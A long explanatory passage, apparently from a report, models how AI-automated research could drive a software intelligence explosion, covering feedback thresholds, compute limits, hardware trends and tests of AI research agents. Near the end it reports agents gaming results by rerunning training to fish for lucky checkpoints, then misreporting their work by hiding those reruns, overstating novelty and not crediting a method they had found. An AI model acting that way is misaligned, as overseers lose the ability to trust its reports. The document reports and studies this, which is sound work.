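| r | Extra research for each doubling | Time for the first three doublings | Gain after a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 times as much as the last | 4, 8 and 16 months | 4 times |
| 1 | 2 times | 4, 4 and 4 months | 8 times |
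| 2 | 1.4 times | 4, 2.8 and 2 months | 68 times |

When r is 2, the doubling times shrink so fast that infinitely many doublings would take only 13.7 months in total, and S would grow without limit as that date approached. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects this to literally happen. Something, such as the effective limits of software, would stop the growth first, but the formula might describe much of the growth well until then.

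In the model used in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025), a loop below the threshold slows down but does not stop, and one that starts fast can achieve a lot before the slowing matters. In one example, r is 0.7 and the first doubling of software efficiency takes a month. The next four doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so software becomes about thirty times more efficient in ten months. Eth and Davidson guess that this is similar to the yearly growth in the capacity of leading AI systems today from software, better chips and higher spending combined. Yudkowsky, by contrast, expected a loop that failed to explode to stall quickly.

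The starting speed is separate from r and depends mainly on how many AI researchers the chips can run. Eth and Davidson estimate that the chips needed to train a leading model in 2025 could afterwards run hundreds of thousands of copies of it. They put the doubling time of software efficiency at about six months, and suggest that full automation of AI research might cut this to a month or two. But they point out that the first systems able to do the work might have to think for thousands of seconds to match one second of an expert's thought. In that case, ten million copies would do no more work than a few thousand experts.

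### What the model leaves out

The model holds r constant, although r must fall to zero as software approaches its effective limits. It leaves out the computing power that researchers need for experiments, and it includes the number of AI researchers but not how clever they are. Ord observes that this describes an explosion of labour, not of intelligence. He treats the model as something like a lower bound, since AI systems could also work on making themselves more intelligent.

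Another assumption is that twice as many researchers get twice as much done. Most of the economic work on this subject starts from a 1995 growth model by the economist Charles Jones, which drops that assumption. For software, with R as current research effort, it can take the form

dS/dt = R^λ × S^(1 − β)

A λ below 1 means that researchers duplicate one another's work, and a positive β means that ideas become harder to find as software improves. If R grows in proportion to S, growth accelerates when λ is greater than β. The threshold is therefore still r = 1, where r = λ/β.

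Duplication does affect how sharply growth accelerates. With λ = 1 and β = 0.5, r is 2 and the doubling times are those in the table. With λ = 0.5 and β = 0.25, r is also 2, but the first three doublings take 4, 3.4 and 2.8 months, and the infinite series of doublings takes 25 months instead of 13.7. So r alone does not determine how long later doublings take, even when the first takes the same time.

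### Estimates of r

Researchers estimate r by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast research effort has grown. If software efficiency doubles every nine months while total research effort doubles every twelve and a half, r is about 1.4. Eth and Davidson collected several such estimates by Epoch AI.

| Field | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Computer vision | 1.4 (90% range 0.8 to 2.4) |
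| Reinforcement learning, measured by the training data needed | 1.6 |
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 |
| Solvers for logical satisfiability problems | 3.5 |

They had no figure for language models, only a preliminary finding from Epoch AI that r was at least as high there as in computer vision. There is therefore the least evidence for language models, the systems that matter most. Chess programs and logic solvers are also poor guides to how quickly anyone could improve a training pipeline.

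Eth and Davidson then adjust these estimates, which mostly cover training efficiency. Including later improvements, such as fine-tuning and better tools around the model, might raise r by up to a factor of two. Including new abilities that don't show up as efficiency might raise it by another factor of two. This brings their best guess to between 1 and 4. But all the data come from years when computing power was growing quickly, so they lower the range to about 0.5 to 2 for fixed hardware.

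These adjustments are informed guesses, and they matter more than the original measurements. The remaining range for r covers very different outcomes. If the first doubling of software efficiency takes four months, then after 13.7 months software is about 4.4 times as efficient if r is 0.5, but has already reached whatever limits exist if r is 2.

Researchers at Epoch AI, which produced most of the underlying estimates, have since argued that existing data cannot settle the question. They first object to how people measure research effort. Counting papers on language models misses ideas from other fields, such as the residual connections in transformers, which came largely from computer vision. Counting only the staff and chips of leading companies misses academic research, where inputs have probably grown more slowly, so including them would raise r. Software measurements are no better,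 since they give only an average rate of improvement over several years, which researchers have to assume was steady.

The choice of inputs can move r across the threshold. One calculation uses OpenAI's growth between 2022 and 2025, giving compute two thirds of the weight and staff one third. In continuous annual rates, compute grew at 1.3 and staff at 0.85, for a weighted average of 1.15. Software efficiency grew at about 1.1, so r was roughly 0.96. Experiment compute would stay fixed in a software intelligence explosion, and accounting for this lowers r to about a third.

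The same researchers also doubt that Jones's model applies to automated AI research. Economists designed it for economies in which research effort grows by a few per cent a year, whereas automation might increase effort by orders of magnitude within a few years. Taken literally, the model implies that enough researchers could make any amount of progress in five minutes. But real researchers have to wait for experiments to finish, and some discoveries depend on earlier ones.

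They therefore call for experiments. A company could give research teams randomly chosen compute budgets and measure how much each achieves, or test how often methods that work in small training runs also work in large ones. Cunningham and colleagues suggest cheaper versions, such as varying the amount of AI labour instead of human labour, or asking managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. Small experiments would narrow the range, but only a company with enough chips for a leading training run can test whether a method works at that scale.

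### Generation time

The formulas so far treat improvement as continuous, as if every discovery instantly made all the AI researchers more productive. In practice, a developer has to build each discovery into a new model or new code before it can help lead to the next one. Ord calls the time taken by one loop of this process the generation time, and shows that growth can approach a vertical asymptote only if this time shrinks towards zero.

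A loop with a minimum generation time can complete only a finite number of turns by any given date. Each turn adds a finite amount, so the total gain by that date is also finite, however large the individual gains.

A feedback loop of self-improvement sustains itself only if the time each generation takes shrinks fast enough. In 1985 the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff imagined AI researchers who double the speed of computers and then work twice as fast on the next doubling. If the first doubling takes two years, the next take one year, six months and three months, and infinitely many doublings fit into four years. But if the times were two years, one year, eight months and six months, each being two years divided by its place in the series, the total would grow without limit, and computer speed would not reach infinity at any finite date. When the times shrink fast enough, the gain per generation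 hardly matters, because even a loop that adds the same amount every time reaches infinity in a finite time.

Training a leading model takes months, so this result greatly changes the r = 2 example. Suppose the AI researchers save up their discoveries for a new model, which replaces the old one every four months. The number of researchers then stays constant within each four-month period.

| Months | Continuous improvement | New model every four months |
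|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 times | 1.7 times |
| 8 | 5.8 times | 3.2 times |
| 12 | 68 times | 7.4 times |
| 16 | past the asymptote | 24 times |
| 20 | past the asymptote | 140 times |
| 24 | past the asymptote | 2,800 times |

The delay removes the asymptote and cuts the first year's gain by a factor of nine. But growth still accelerates, and a 2,800-fold gain in two years would not be modest. Long training runs are therefore a good argument against takeoff in days or weeks, but a much weaker one against takeoff within a few years.

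Developers could also shorten training runs. Eth and Davidson give the example of a thirtyfold gain in training efficiency. A company could use a factor of three to finish in a third of the time and the remaining factor of ten to train a more capable system. Eth and Davidson think that if runs kept getting shorter this way, the need to retrain would probably delay a software intelligence explosion but not prevent it. However, a run that takes a third of the time on the same chips uses only a third of the compute, so each reduction in training time uses up efficiency that could have made the system more capable.

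Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can fall arbitrarily close to zero. An agent can already rewrite the instructions and tools around its own model in seconds, but the gains probably run out quickly if the model stays the same. Better pretraining takes months, and developing a successor to the machines that print the most advanced chips could take decades.

Suppose training runs start at four months and each is 10% shorter than the last. Infinitely many runs would then fit within 40 months, so capability could grow toward infinity in that time. If no run could be shorter than one month, runs would reach that minimum after about 30 months, and from then on one would finish each month. If each run improved capability by a fixed percentage, growth would then be exponential, though far faster than today's. Ord finds this pattern plausible: steady exponential growth at human speed,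 a period of acceleration while generation times fall, exponential growth at machine speed, and finally a plateau.

So nobody can confirm an explosion from a few months of rising growth. If a measure of intelligence grew by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, its growth would be faster than exponential, but the pattern could continue indefinitely without an asymptote. Ord suggests tracking generation times as well, and proposes that governments might require leading companies to report them.

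### When AI does only part of the research

The threshold of r = 1 applies when AI does all the research. While people still do much of it, doubling software efficiency less than doubles research effort. If effort grows as S^k, where S is software efficiency and k is below 1, each doubling takes 2^(1/r − k) times as long as the one before, and the loop sustains itself only when r × k is greater than 1.

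Cunningham and colleagues split k into two links that companies could in principle measure. The first is how much capability rises when software improves, which they measure with Epoch AI's combined index of many benchmarks. Past models suggest that doubling effective compute adds about 4.5 points to the index. The second is how much each extra point raises research effort. They take r to be 1, because software efficiency and research inputs have both been roughly tripling each year. With r at 1, the loop sustains itself only if a 4.5-point gain doubles research effort, or about 15% for each point.

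Cunningham and colleagues compare two Anthropic models to see how close AI companies are to a self-sustaining loop. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025, when it was unclear whether AI made engineers any faster. In a later survey, Anthropic's staff estimated that AI had made them four times as productive. Spread evenly over 16 points, a fourfold gain comes to 9% a point, so the loop is a little over half as strong as it needs to be to sustain itself. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, but that each point now raises productivity more than it used to.

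Both numbers in this comparison could easily be wrong by enough to reverse it. If the first 8 points made no difference and the last 8 produced the entire fourfold gain, each of the later points would be worth 19%, which is above the threshold. The threshold also depends on r. It falls to about 8% if r is 2, the top of Eth and Davidson's range, in which case the loop would already be sustaining itself, and rises to about 31% if r is 0.5.

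In a note for METR, two of the paper's authors call the calibration very loose and a first draft. They list several reasons an acceleration might fizzle out, but they find none of the evidence overwhelming and say they cannot rule out a long, rapid acceleration.

The acceleration might also stay narrow, a possibility that Cunningham and colleagues model separately. AI could keep the loop going by getting better at optimising training code, while abilities that depend on scarce data lagged behind. Software efficiency would then improve faster and faster with little effect on most of the economy, at least until some discovery, such as a way to learn from far fewer examples, improved other abilities too.

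### Several loops at once

Software is only one part of the feedback, because more capable AI can also lead to more hardware and data. A 2026 working paper by Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek gives a general method for combining these loops, and Cunningham and colleagues adopt that method.

Suppose that software 1% better speeds up gains in software by 0.6% and gains in hardware by 0.5%, and that hardware 1% better speeds up gains in hardware by 0.6% and gains in software by 0.5%. Neither loop can sustain itself alone, because 0.6 is less than 1. But if both technologies are 1% better, both improve 1.1% faster, so together they sustain an acceleration. For any number of technologies, the test is whether the largest eigenvalue of the table of these effects is greater than 1. (The eigenvalue is the factor by which the whole system of effects multiplies a suitably balanced improvement,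 here 1.1.)

A low value of r therefore does not rule out acceleration. But acceleration that depended on new hardware would have to wait for factories, so it would probably be slower than acceleration in software alone.

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, applies the same mathematics to the spread of ideas between companies. Burtsev starts with a reproduction number like the one for infectious diseases:

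R = χ × a / σ

Here *a* is how much an advance in AI's research ability would raise later research productivity if nothing got in the way, *χ* is the share of this gain that survives testing, training and deployment in a new system, and *σ* is how quickly research gets harder as capability rises. A small advance leads to a larger one in the next development cycle if *R* is above 1, and its effects die away if *R* is below 1.

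In this model, more spending or more researchers can speed up progress without changing R, so fast progress does not prove that a loop sustains itself. A loop that has only just passed the threshold can also look like ordinary acceleration at first. Even with unlimited research effort, a small advance can grow by at most a factor of R in each cycle. With R at 1.5 and a six-month cycle, the advance would take at least ten months to double. This agrees with Ord's conclusion about generation time, although Burtsev uses a different kind of equation.

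When ideas spread between them, three companies can each have an R below 1 and still together sustain their own acceleration, because each company's advances raise the others' productivity. Measurements from a single company could therefore underestimate the feedback loop.

Burtsev also simulates how the strength of feedback might affect the time from AGI to superintelligence. Burtsev places AGI halfway to the limit of the current approach and superintelligence 80% of the way there, and assumes that AGI would arrive in 24 years without feedback.

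| Feedback strength (a) | Years until AGI | Years from AGI to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24 | 72 |
| 0.5 (R always below 1) | 21 | 53 |
| 3 (R slightly above 1 for a time) | 13 | 12 |
| 6 | 8.4 | 2.7 |
| 15 | 4.5 | 0.45 |

Burtsev chose the feedback strengths to produce different outcomes, and no measurements constrain them, so the results are not forecasts, but the contrast between the last two columns is useful. Going from no feedback to the strongest shortens the time to AGI about fivefold and the later interval 160-fold, because the feedback has had longer to compound by then. People who agree about when AGI will arrive may therefore disagree greatly about what happens next.

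In every simulation, R eventually drops below 1 because research becomes infinitely hard at the assumed limit. A new approach could move the limit and start another burst of acceleration.

### How far from the threshold

Ramez Naam, a futurist and science fiction writer, argued in September 2026 that, based on the best current data, the loop would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. On a scale where a loop sustains itself at 1, today's loop would be between 0.1 and 0.2, compared with almost 0.6 from the Anthropic survey. Naam expects AI to improve itself autonomously at some point, but doubts that this will lead to runaway superintelligence without a major conceptual breakthrough.

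Figures that Cunningham and colleagues cite can produce a shortfall of this size. They caution that making people more productive raises research effort proportionally less, because labour is only one of the inputs. By one estimate they mention, researchers' salaries are about a third of the cost of training models. If labour has a third of the weight and the other inputs stay the same, making labour four times as productive multiplies total research effort by 4^(1/3), or about 1.6. Over 16 points on the index, this is a gain of 2.9% a point, a fifth of the 15% threshold. If AI has only doubled researchers' productivity, the gain is about 1.5% a point, a tenth of the threshold.

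If r is about 1, five to ten is therefore a reasonable range for the loop's average strength since early 2025. The range is a weaker guide to the loop's current strength, because any recent rise would be only partly reflected in the average.

The choice of axes can also mislead. Ord's example is Elo ratings, which rank chess players on a logarithmic scale. Chess programs have improved along a roughly straight line in Elo, but exponentially in their odds of beating a given opponent, and neither scale is obviously the right one. A graph of AI capability against research effort has the same ambiguity.

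A flattening curve on Epoch AI's index is not evidence that the self-improvement loop is weak. Suppose that each doubling of total research adds 9 points to the index. The first 9 points take one unit of research, the next 9 take two, and the next 9 take four, so returns measured in index points diminish severely. But if 4.5 points correspond to a doubling of software efficiency, each doubling of research doubles efficiency twice. That makes r equal to 2, which is enough for a fully automated loop to accelerate.

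The calculation by Cunningham and colleagues avoids this problem because it covers the whole loop. It multiplies the index points gained from better software by the research effort gained per point, so rescaling the index doesn't change the product. Any claim that the loop must be some number of times stronger also needs to hold regardless of the index's scale.

Such a multiple is also hard to use for predicting what happens after automation, because automation could change k. With r at 1, a loop strength of 0.2 today means k is 0.2. If AI took over all the research and could make progress without more experiment compute, k would rise to 1, and the loop would become five times stronger without a conceptual breakthrough. If labour instead kept only a third of the weight and experiment compute stayed fixed, k would rise to about a third, and the loop would remain well below the threshold.

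## How far computing power limits self-improvement

A company that could run a million AI researchers would still have to test their ideas, because theory rarely predicts whether a change to a training recipe will help. Each test uses chips, so if the number of chips is fixed, adding researchers leaves fewer for each idea. Ideas that help only at large scale need especially large tests.

### Three uses for the same chips

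A company that automates its research has to divide its chips among running the AI researchers, running their experiments and training the final model. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to final training runs and the other 90% to experiments. Running AI researchers took very little compute at that time, but OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months.

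Suppose a company has 100,000 chips and uses 10,000 of them to train its next model. If each AI researcher runs on one chip and its experiments continuously use another nine, the remaining 90,000 chips can support 9,000 researchers.

If better software let each chip run two researchers instead of one, the company could support only about 9,470 researchers, a gain of 5%, because each researcher would still need nine chips for experiments. Research would double only if the experiments also needed half as many chips.

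A larger final model makes the shortage worse. If the company gives its next model 20,000 chips, it has 80,000 left, enough for 8,000 of the original researchers. But if experiments have to grow in proportion to the final model, each researcher needs eighteen chips for experiments, and the company can support only about 4,200 researchers.

*My picture of the present in AI*, a 2026 essay, estimates the speed-up from AI at 1.6 times for engineering but only 1.15 to 1.2 times for overall AI progress. The overall figure is lower because engineering is only part of research labour, and progress also depends on experiment compute, larger training runs and data.

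### Enough chips to think with

A shortage of chips can limit AI systems that do research even before they try an experiment, because the systems themselves need chips to run. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) models only this use of chips, leaving out experiments and final training. It separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, from efficiency, the amount of work each chip does on those tasks. Most earlier models assume that enough weak researchers can match a strong one. Tadepalli finds this implausible, since it implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

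Suppose the chips can do nine times as much work as the human staff. If AI can do half the tasks, total research is about 4.2 times what the staff could do alone, using Tadepalli's choice of figure for how much research tasks depend on one another. If AI can do 90% of the tasks, total research is 10 times as much. Automating the last 10% then adds nothing, because the same chips spread their work over more tasks. More efficient chips don't help much either while people still have to do half the tasks. Doubling the chips' efficiency raises the multiple from 4.2 to 4.7, and unlimited efficiency would raise it only to 5.9.

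A software intelligence explosion therefore needs both capability and efficiency to improve fast enough. Tadepalli estimates a return of 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency, and each has to be above 1. Both 95% intervals (0.60 to 8.22 for capability and 0.45 to 2.52 for efficiency) extend below 1. An explosion occurs in 49% of the simulations overall. It occurs in 85% of the fifth of simulations with the fastest efficiency progress and in none of the fifth with the slowest. Limits on experiments would lower these percentages.

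### The elasticity of substitution

The example of the 100,000 chips assumed that every researcher needs a fixed amount of experiment compute. Real researchers can partly make up for limited compute by thinking harder about which experiment to run or getting more out of the results. Economists measure how easily one input can replace another with the elasticity of substitution, σ. It is high for butter and margarine, because a baker can use either, and zero for left and right shoes, because extra right shoes can't replace a missing left one.

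Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, apply a standard formula to AI research:

F = (γK^((σ − 1)/σ) + (1 − γ)L^((σ − 1)/σ))^(σ/(σ − 1))

Here F is effective research effort, K is experiment compute, L is research labour from people and AI, and γ is the weight on compute, between 0 and 1. When σ is 1, the formula becomes F = K^γ × L^(1 − γ). The table shows the factor by which research effort grows as labour increases, with experiment compute fixed and the two inputs weighted equally.

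| σ | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 4.6 | 330 | No limit |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | No limit |
| 0.893 | 2.9 | 16 | 325 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

When σ is above 1, compute never caps research effort, and the test for a software intelligence explosion is still whether r, the returns to software research, is above 1. When σ is 1, r × (1 − γ) has to be above 1, so if γ, the weight on compute, is two thirds, r has to be above 3. When σ is below 1, research effort has a ceiling, and progress can keep accelerating only if ideas become easier to find as software improves. Whitfill and Wu consider it fairly implausible that ideas become easier to find, because a constant number of human researchers could then already produce an explosion.

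But a ceiling can be very high. With an elasticity (σ) of 0.893, research effort could still grow more than 300-fold before the lack of chips stopped it. An elasticity slightly below 1 therefore rules out endless acceleration but not a very large burst of progress. Self-improvement would be modest only if σ were well below 1.

### Two answers from the same data

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from 27 observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, each covering one company in one year. Over this period, compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay. If companies responded by using far more compute per employee, that suggests compute and labour can replace each other. In the simplest version of the analysis, σ is the percentage by which compute per employee rises when pay rises by 1% relative to the price of compute. This version gave an estimate of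 2.58, which would make a software intelligence explosion possible.

The companies may also have bought so much compute because useful experiments had to grow along with their largest models. To account for this, Whitfill and Wu ran a second analysis that counts experiments close to the scale of the largest models instead of raw compute. These experiments became more expensive relative to researchers' pay, because the models grew faster than the price of computing fell. The analysis estimated σ at −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value for goods that are useful only together, like left and right shoes. If σ is zero, additional AI researchers would add nothing without more chips, no matter how many there were.

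The data are too weak to decide between the two. Headcounts include staff who do no research, and some of the pay figures come from job advertisements. Whitfill and Wu also had no direct figures for experiment compute, so they assumed it was a third of training compute at every company in every year, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate for the same company and year that puts experiment compute at nine times the compute for final training, though the two sources may define research and training differently.

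An error in the ratio would affect the estimate of σ only if the ratio changed over time. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that such a change could make their second result badly wrong, because they in effect assumed that the number of large experiments a company could run never changed.

The second result is also hard to take literally. If the number of large experiments stayed the same for ten years and labour could not replace them, research effort did not grow, even though companies hired many more researchers. Software progress should then have slowed as ideas became harder to find, and there is no clear sign that it did. Either the number of large experiments grew, or the additional researchers partly made up for the lack of growth.

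The first result is fragile too. When Whitfill and Wu calculated the price of compute differently, the estimate fell from 2.58 to 0.893. They describe the results as qualitatively unchanged, but the new estimate is below the threshold of 1, although the difference from 1 is not statistically significant. Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

### Getting more from each experiment

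Tom Davidson argues that AI researchers could get around a shortage of compute for experiments by running smaller experiments, choosing their experiments better, and writing more efficient code so that each experiment needs fewer chips.

Small experiments can save a lot of compute. Suppose AI researchers have 1,000 ideas and test each with a thousandth of the compute of the largest training run. Together these tests use as much compute as one full run. If 50 ideas look promising, testing those at a thirtieth of full scale uses the compute of another 1.7 runs, and if five still look promising, testing them at full scale takes five more. The total is about eight full runs, compared with a thousand if every idea were tested at full scale. But most of that compute goes to the final tests, and ten times as many ideas of the same quality would need ten times as many final tests.

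Choosing experiments better would help researchers get more from limited computing power, up to a point. If one experiment in twenty now leads to an improvement, researchers who ran only the successful ones would get twenty times as many improvements from the same chips. After that, they could gain more only by finding ideas that each produced a larger improvement.

More efficient code reduces the compute needed for every experiment and for the largest training run by the same factor. If the company uses the saved compute to train a more capable final model, and its experiments must grow with that model, it can run no more large experiments than before. It could instead delay training a more capable model and use the saved compute for research.

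Davidson's argument is weakest for ideas whose results in small tests are misleading. Epoch AI's Anson Ho quotes Alex Paino, who helped pretrain OpenAI's GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale." Rejecting a good idea because it fails a small test may be a worse mistake, since researchers then never test it at large scale. Ho's examples are training on human feedback and training models to reason, which would probably have been of little use to a model as small as GPT-2 but became very important for larger ones.

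AI researchers could reduce both kinds of mistake by testing an idea at several small sizes and checking whether its advantage grows. The transformer's advantage over older networks was already growing in small training runs. This method would not have worked for reasoning, because a model that never solves a problem gets no reward to learn from. But researchers can test a new kind of reinforcement learning on an existing large model, which can take far less compute than pretraining, as it did for DeepSeek's R1-Zero. The bottleneck limits changes to the network's basic design more, because each full-scale test requires training a new model from the start.

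Davidson's replies are strongest for reinforcement learning, training environments and code, because AI can test many changes to these without repeating pretraining. Ho also suggests that better environments might be enough for a software intelligence explosion. He expects compute bottlenecks to be strong overall, but puts about a 15% chance on five orders of magnitude of software progress in a year once AI research is automated.

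The most direct evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, the investigation took eleven weeks, and METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the company's recent acceleration. METR also saw no evidence that training compute, experiment compute, algorithms or data would significantly hold back progress in the next 12 months, according to a passage quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. It had little confidence in this finding because its view had changed several times as it received more detailed information. Anthropic removed most of the key evidence from the public version of the assessment. The finding also applies to a company whose stock of chips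 is still growing, so it does not show what would happen if the stock were fixed.

### Why training compute may grow more slowly

The compute used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020 (90% interval of four to six times), according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026. The growth has come from more chips, better chips and longer training, and at least two of these trends will be hard to sustain.

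Training runs have been getting about 1.4 times longer each year. Epoch AI estimates that runs of more than about nine months make little economic sense, because a company that starts later with better chips and software can finish first. It expects leading companies to reach that length around 2027. If runs stopped getting longer and nothing else changed, annual growth in training compute would fall from fivefold to about 3.6-fold.

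The number of chips is a bigger problem. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, while the world's stock of AI computing power tripled in 2025. OpenAI could grow faster than the world's stock because it had only 10 to 15% of it at the end of 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic together had about 15 to 20%. If they started with 20% and kept growing fourfold a year while the world's stock tripled, they would have about 40% after two and a half years and more than 80% after five. From then on, they could grow only about as fast as chip production.

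Growth in chip production has slowed. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023, but has grown only about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Faster growth would be expensive. Companies were on course to spend almost $1 trillion on AI chips and data centres in 2026, close to 1% of world output. The computing power a dollar buys grows about 49% a year, so fourfold annual growth in computing power would require spending to grow about 2.7-fold a year. Starting from $1 trillion, spending would reach about $19 trillion in three years, nearly a fifth of today's world output. Epoch AI concludes that growth at this pace is feasible only if AI dramatically speeds up the economy.

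Even if spending on chips stayed constant, the stock of chips would grow every year. But slower growth in compute could also slow progress in software. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) assume that investment in compute drives algorithmic progress. In their model, the length of task that AI can complete grows at a rate proportional to the growth rate of compute. If that length had been doubling every seven months, halving the growth rate of compute would make it double every fourteen months instead.

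Their assumption rules out a software intelligence explosion, so the model cannot be evidence against one. If AI researchers can make up for scarce experiments, a slowdown in hardware would instead make software more important. If compute grew only 2.5-fold a year, a tenfold improvement in software would equal two and a half years of hardware growth, compared with about 17 months at the fivefold rate.

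### How far AI could speed up hardware

A company with a better AI system can get more chips quickly by outbidding others for existing ones. In the first quarter of 2026, Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion. It then agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, an existing xAI data centre with computing power equal to about 300,000 Nvidia H100 chips, and part of a second one, for up to $15 billion a year. A company with a tenth of the world's AI computing power could in principle increase its share almost tenfold in this way, though its rivals would lose what it gained and prices would rise. By May 2026, the price of renting a chip had already risen by about 30% that year.

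The supply of chips is closer to fixed for the world as a whole than for the leading company. A company whose AI is improving quickly could attract enough revenue and investment to get a larger share of the chips, which would let it run more experiments and more AI researchers. This loop could play out within months, but it ends when the company has most of the available chips.

Adding to the world's stock of computing power takes longer. A data centre that uses a gigawatt of power, about as much as a million American homes, takes about two years to build. AI could speed up the design of chips and buildings, plan construction and find faults in factories. Suppose planning takes six of the 24 months and AI eliminates this time. The other 18 months remain, so the whole project is only a third faster, and larger gains would require faster physical work.

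Some delays come from local opposition rather than engineering problems. Cunningham and colleagues cite reports that local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026, and that developers had cancelled $85 billion worth of projects in three years. Even if better AI makes new data centres more profitable, their neighbours might be no more willing to accept them.

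At today's pace, a large data centre ordered on the day AI took over a company's research would open about two years later. Until then, the company would have to rely on better software and on chips already built or ordered.

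## Whether AI can discover better ways to train AI

A company with a fixed stock of chips can still make progress if its AI researchers find better training methods. Carrying out a known method is easier than finding a better one, and AI systems already carry out known methods fairly well. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) gave agents ten hours on a single H100 chip to turn small base models into useful assistants. A system from the startup Intology later beat the human baseline on this test, though only with huge amounts of compute, according to Import AI (2026), a newsletter by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. But an AI that only follows known methods can at most raise its successor to the level of the best known system.

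### Rediscovering a human invention

When an AI fails to find a better training method, it may have lacked the skill, or there may have been nothing better to find. Epoch AI avoided this ambiguity by choosing a problem that people had recently solved. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports how close AI agents came to the human solution without having seen it.

The hidden solution was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a method from the January 2026 paper *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*. Ordinary reinforcement learning gives a whole attempt a single grade. If a program crashes on an empty list, the model learns only that the attempt failed, even though the error message explains why. SDPO gets feedback on every token by showing the model the message and having it reassess its own attempt. It then trains the model to write as if it had known about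 the error from the start.

Epoch AI gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 3,000 GPU-hours each and no internet access. Each had to think of a new training technique, write the code, run experiments and keep trying until it beat a strong existing method or gave up. The score was the share of SDPO's improvement that the agent achieved:

share = (agent's score − baseline score) / (SDPO's score − baseline score)

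If the baseline scored 40 and SDPO scored 50, for example, an agent that reached 43.5 would have achieved 35% of the gain. Sol achieved 35% on a generous reading, but its technique made training much slower, and part of its improvement came from outside the scope of the task. When Epoch AI compared scores after similar training times and excluded the out-of-scope improvement, Sol's share fell to 15%, and even this seems to have come from copying earlier methods. Fable 5's technique did not improve performance.

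The part that didn't count came from luck. Both agents had repeated nearly identical training runs, which made it more likely that one would score well by chance. If the scores of such runs have a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten will typically be about 1.5 points above the average, even if the new technique does nothing. The agents' transcripts show that they recognised this, and Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved copies of the model).

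Fable 5's write-up mentioned the repeats only in passing, and Sol's left them out. Both write-ups also overstated how novel their techniques were. Owen and Bye conclude that people would have to check all of the AI's research carefully, which removes some of the benefit of delegating it.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 came out before Epoch AI finished the study. Both showed signs of having memorised the SDPO paper, so the study could test only whether they could make the method work, not whether they would have invented it. Astra got the highest score of any model by partly rebuilding SDPO. It did not mention SDPO in its write-up, although it had searched the code for that name. Fable 5.1 started to build SDPO but abandoned it after several experiments gave disappointing results. Even Fable 5 with the full text of the paper did not match the original result. The agents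 therefore had trouble implementing a new method as well as inventing one.

This comparison is harsh on the agents in one respect, because it measures them against SDPO, which Epoch AI chose because it had worked. Most human research projects produce nothing as good, and a capable human team with the same budget and no knowledge of SDPO might also have failed. One lucky idea could also have changed the result completely, since there was only one hidden method to find.

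### Research questions without a score

Agents in Epoch AI's test had a numerical score to improve, but *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on questions whose answers no program could grade. The researchers took the central questions of two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet made public. An agent wrote its own paper on each question, and the original authors reviewed it as they would a conference submission.

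One question was whether researchers can measure and control a language model's personality traits by changing its weights. The other was how to build a detector that warns when a model for analysing tables of data is becoming less accurate on new data. Neither was about training a stronger model, so the study tests general research skill.

The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8. Each had six days, $3,000 for running the model, further credits for GPUs, and full access to the web. The researchers stepped in three times, to work around a software bug, to extend the original five-day deadline by a day, and to ask for more readable drafts.

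The agents handled all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty GPU set-ups and ran hundreds of experiments. Nine of the eleven collaborators who answered a survey beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix. The original researchers thought the agents' first hypotheses were reasonable and similar to their own early ideas, and found a few minor results interesting, such as evidence that training a model only on the style of misaligned answers does not make it misbehave more broadly.

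The agents did much worse once their first ideas ran into trouble. The one studying personality traits had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other rejected all six approaches it considered for the detector within fourteen hours, mostly based on small experiments with artificially altered data. It spent its remaining 110 hours arguing that no such detector could exist. When AI reviewers criticised their drafts, both agents added caveats and narrowed their claims instead of redesigning the experiments. They spent only $1,130 and $1,235 of their $3,000, according to R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment*.

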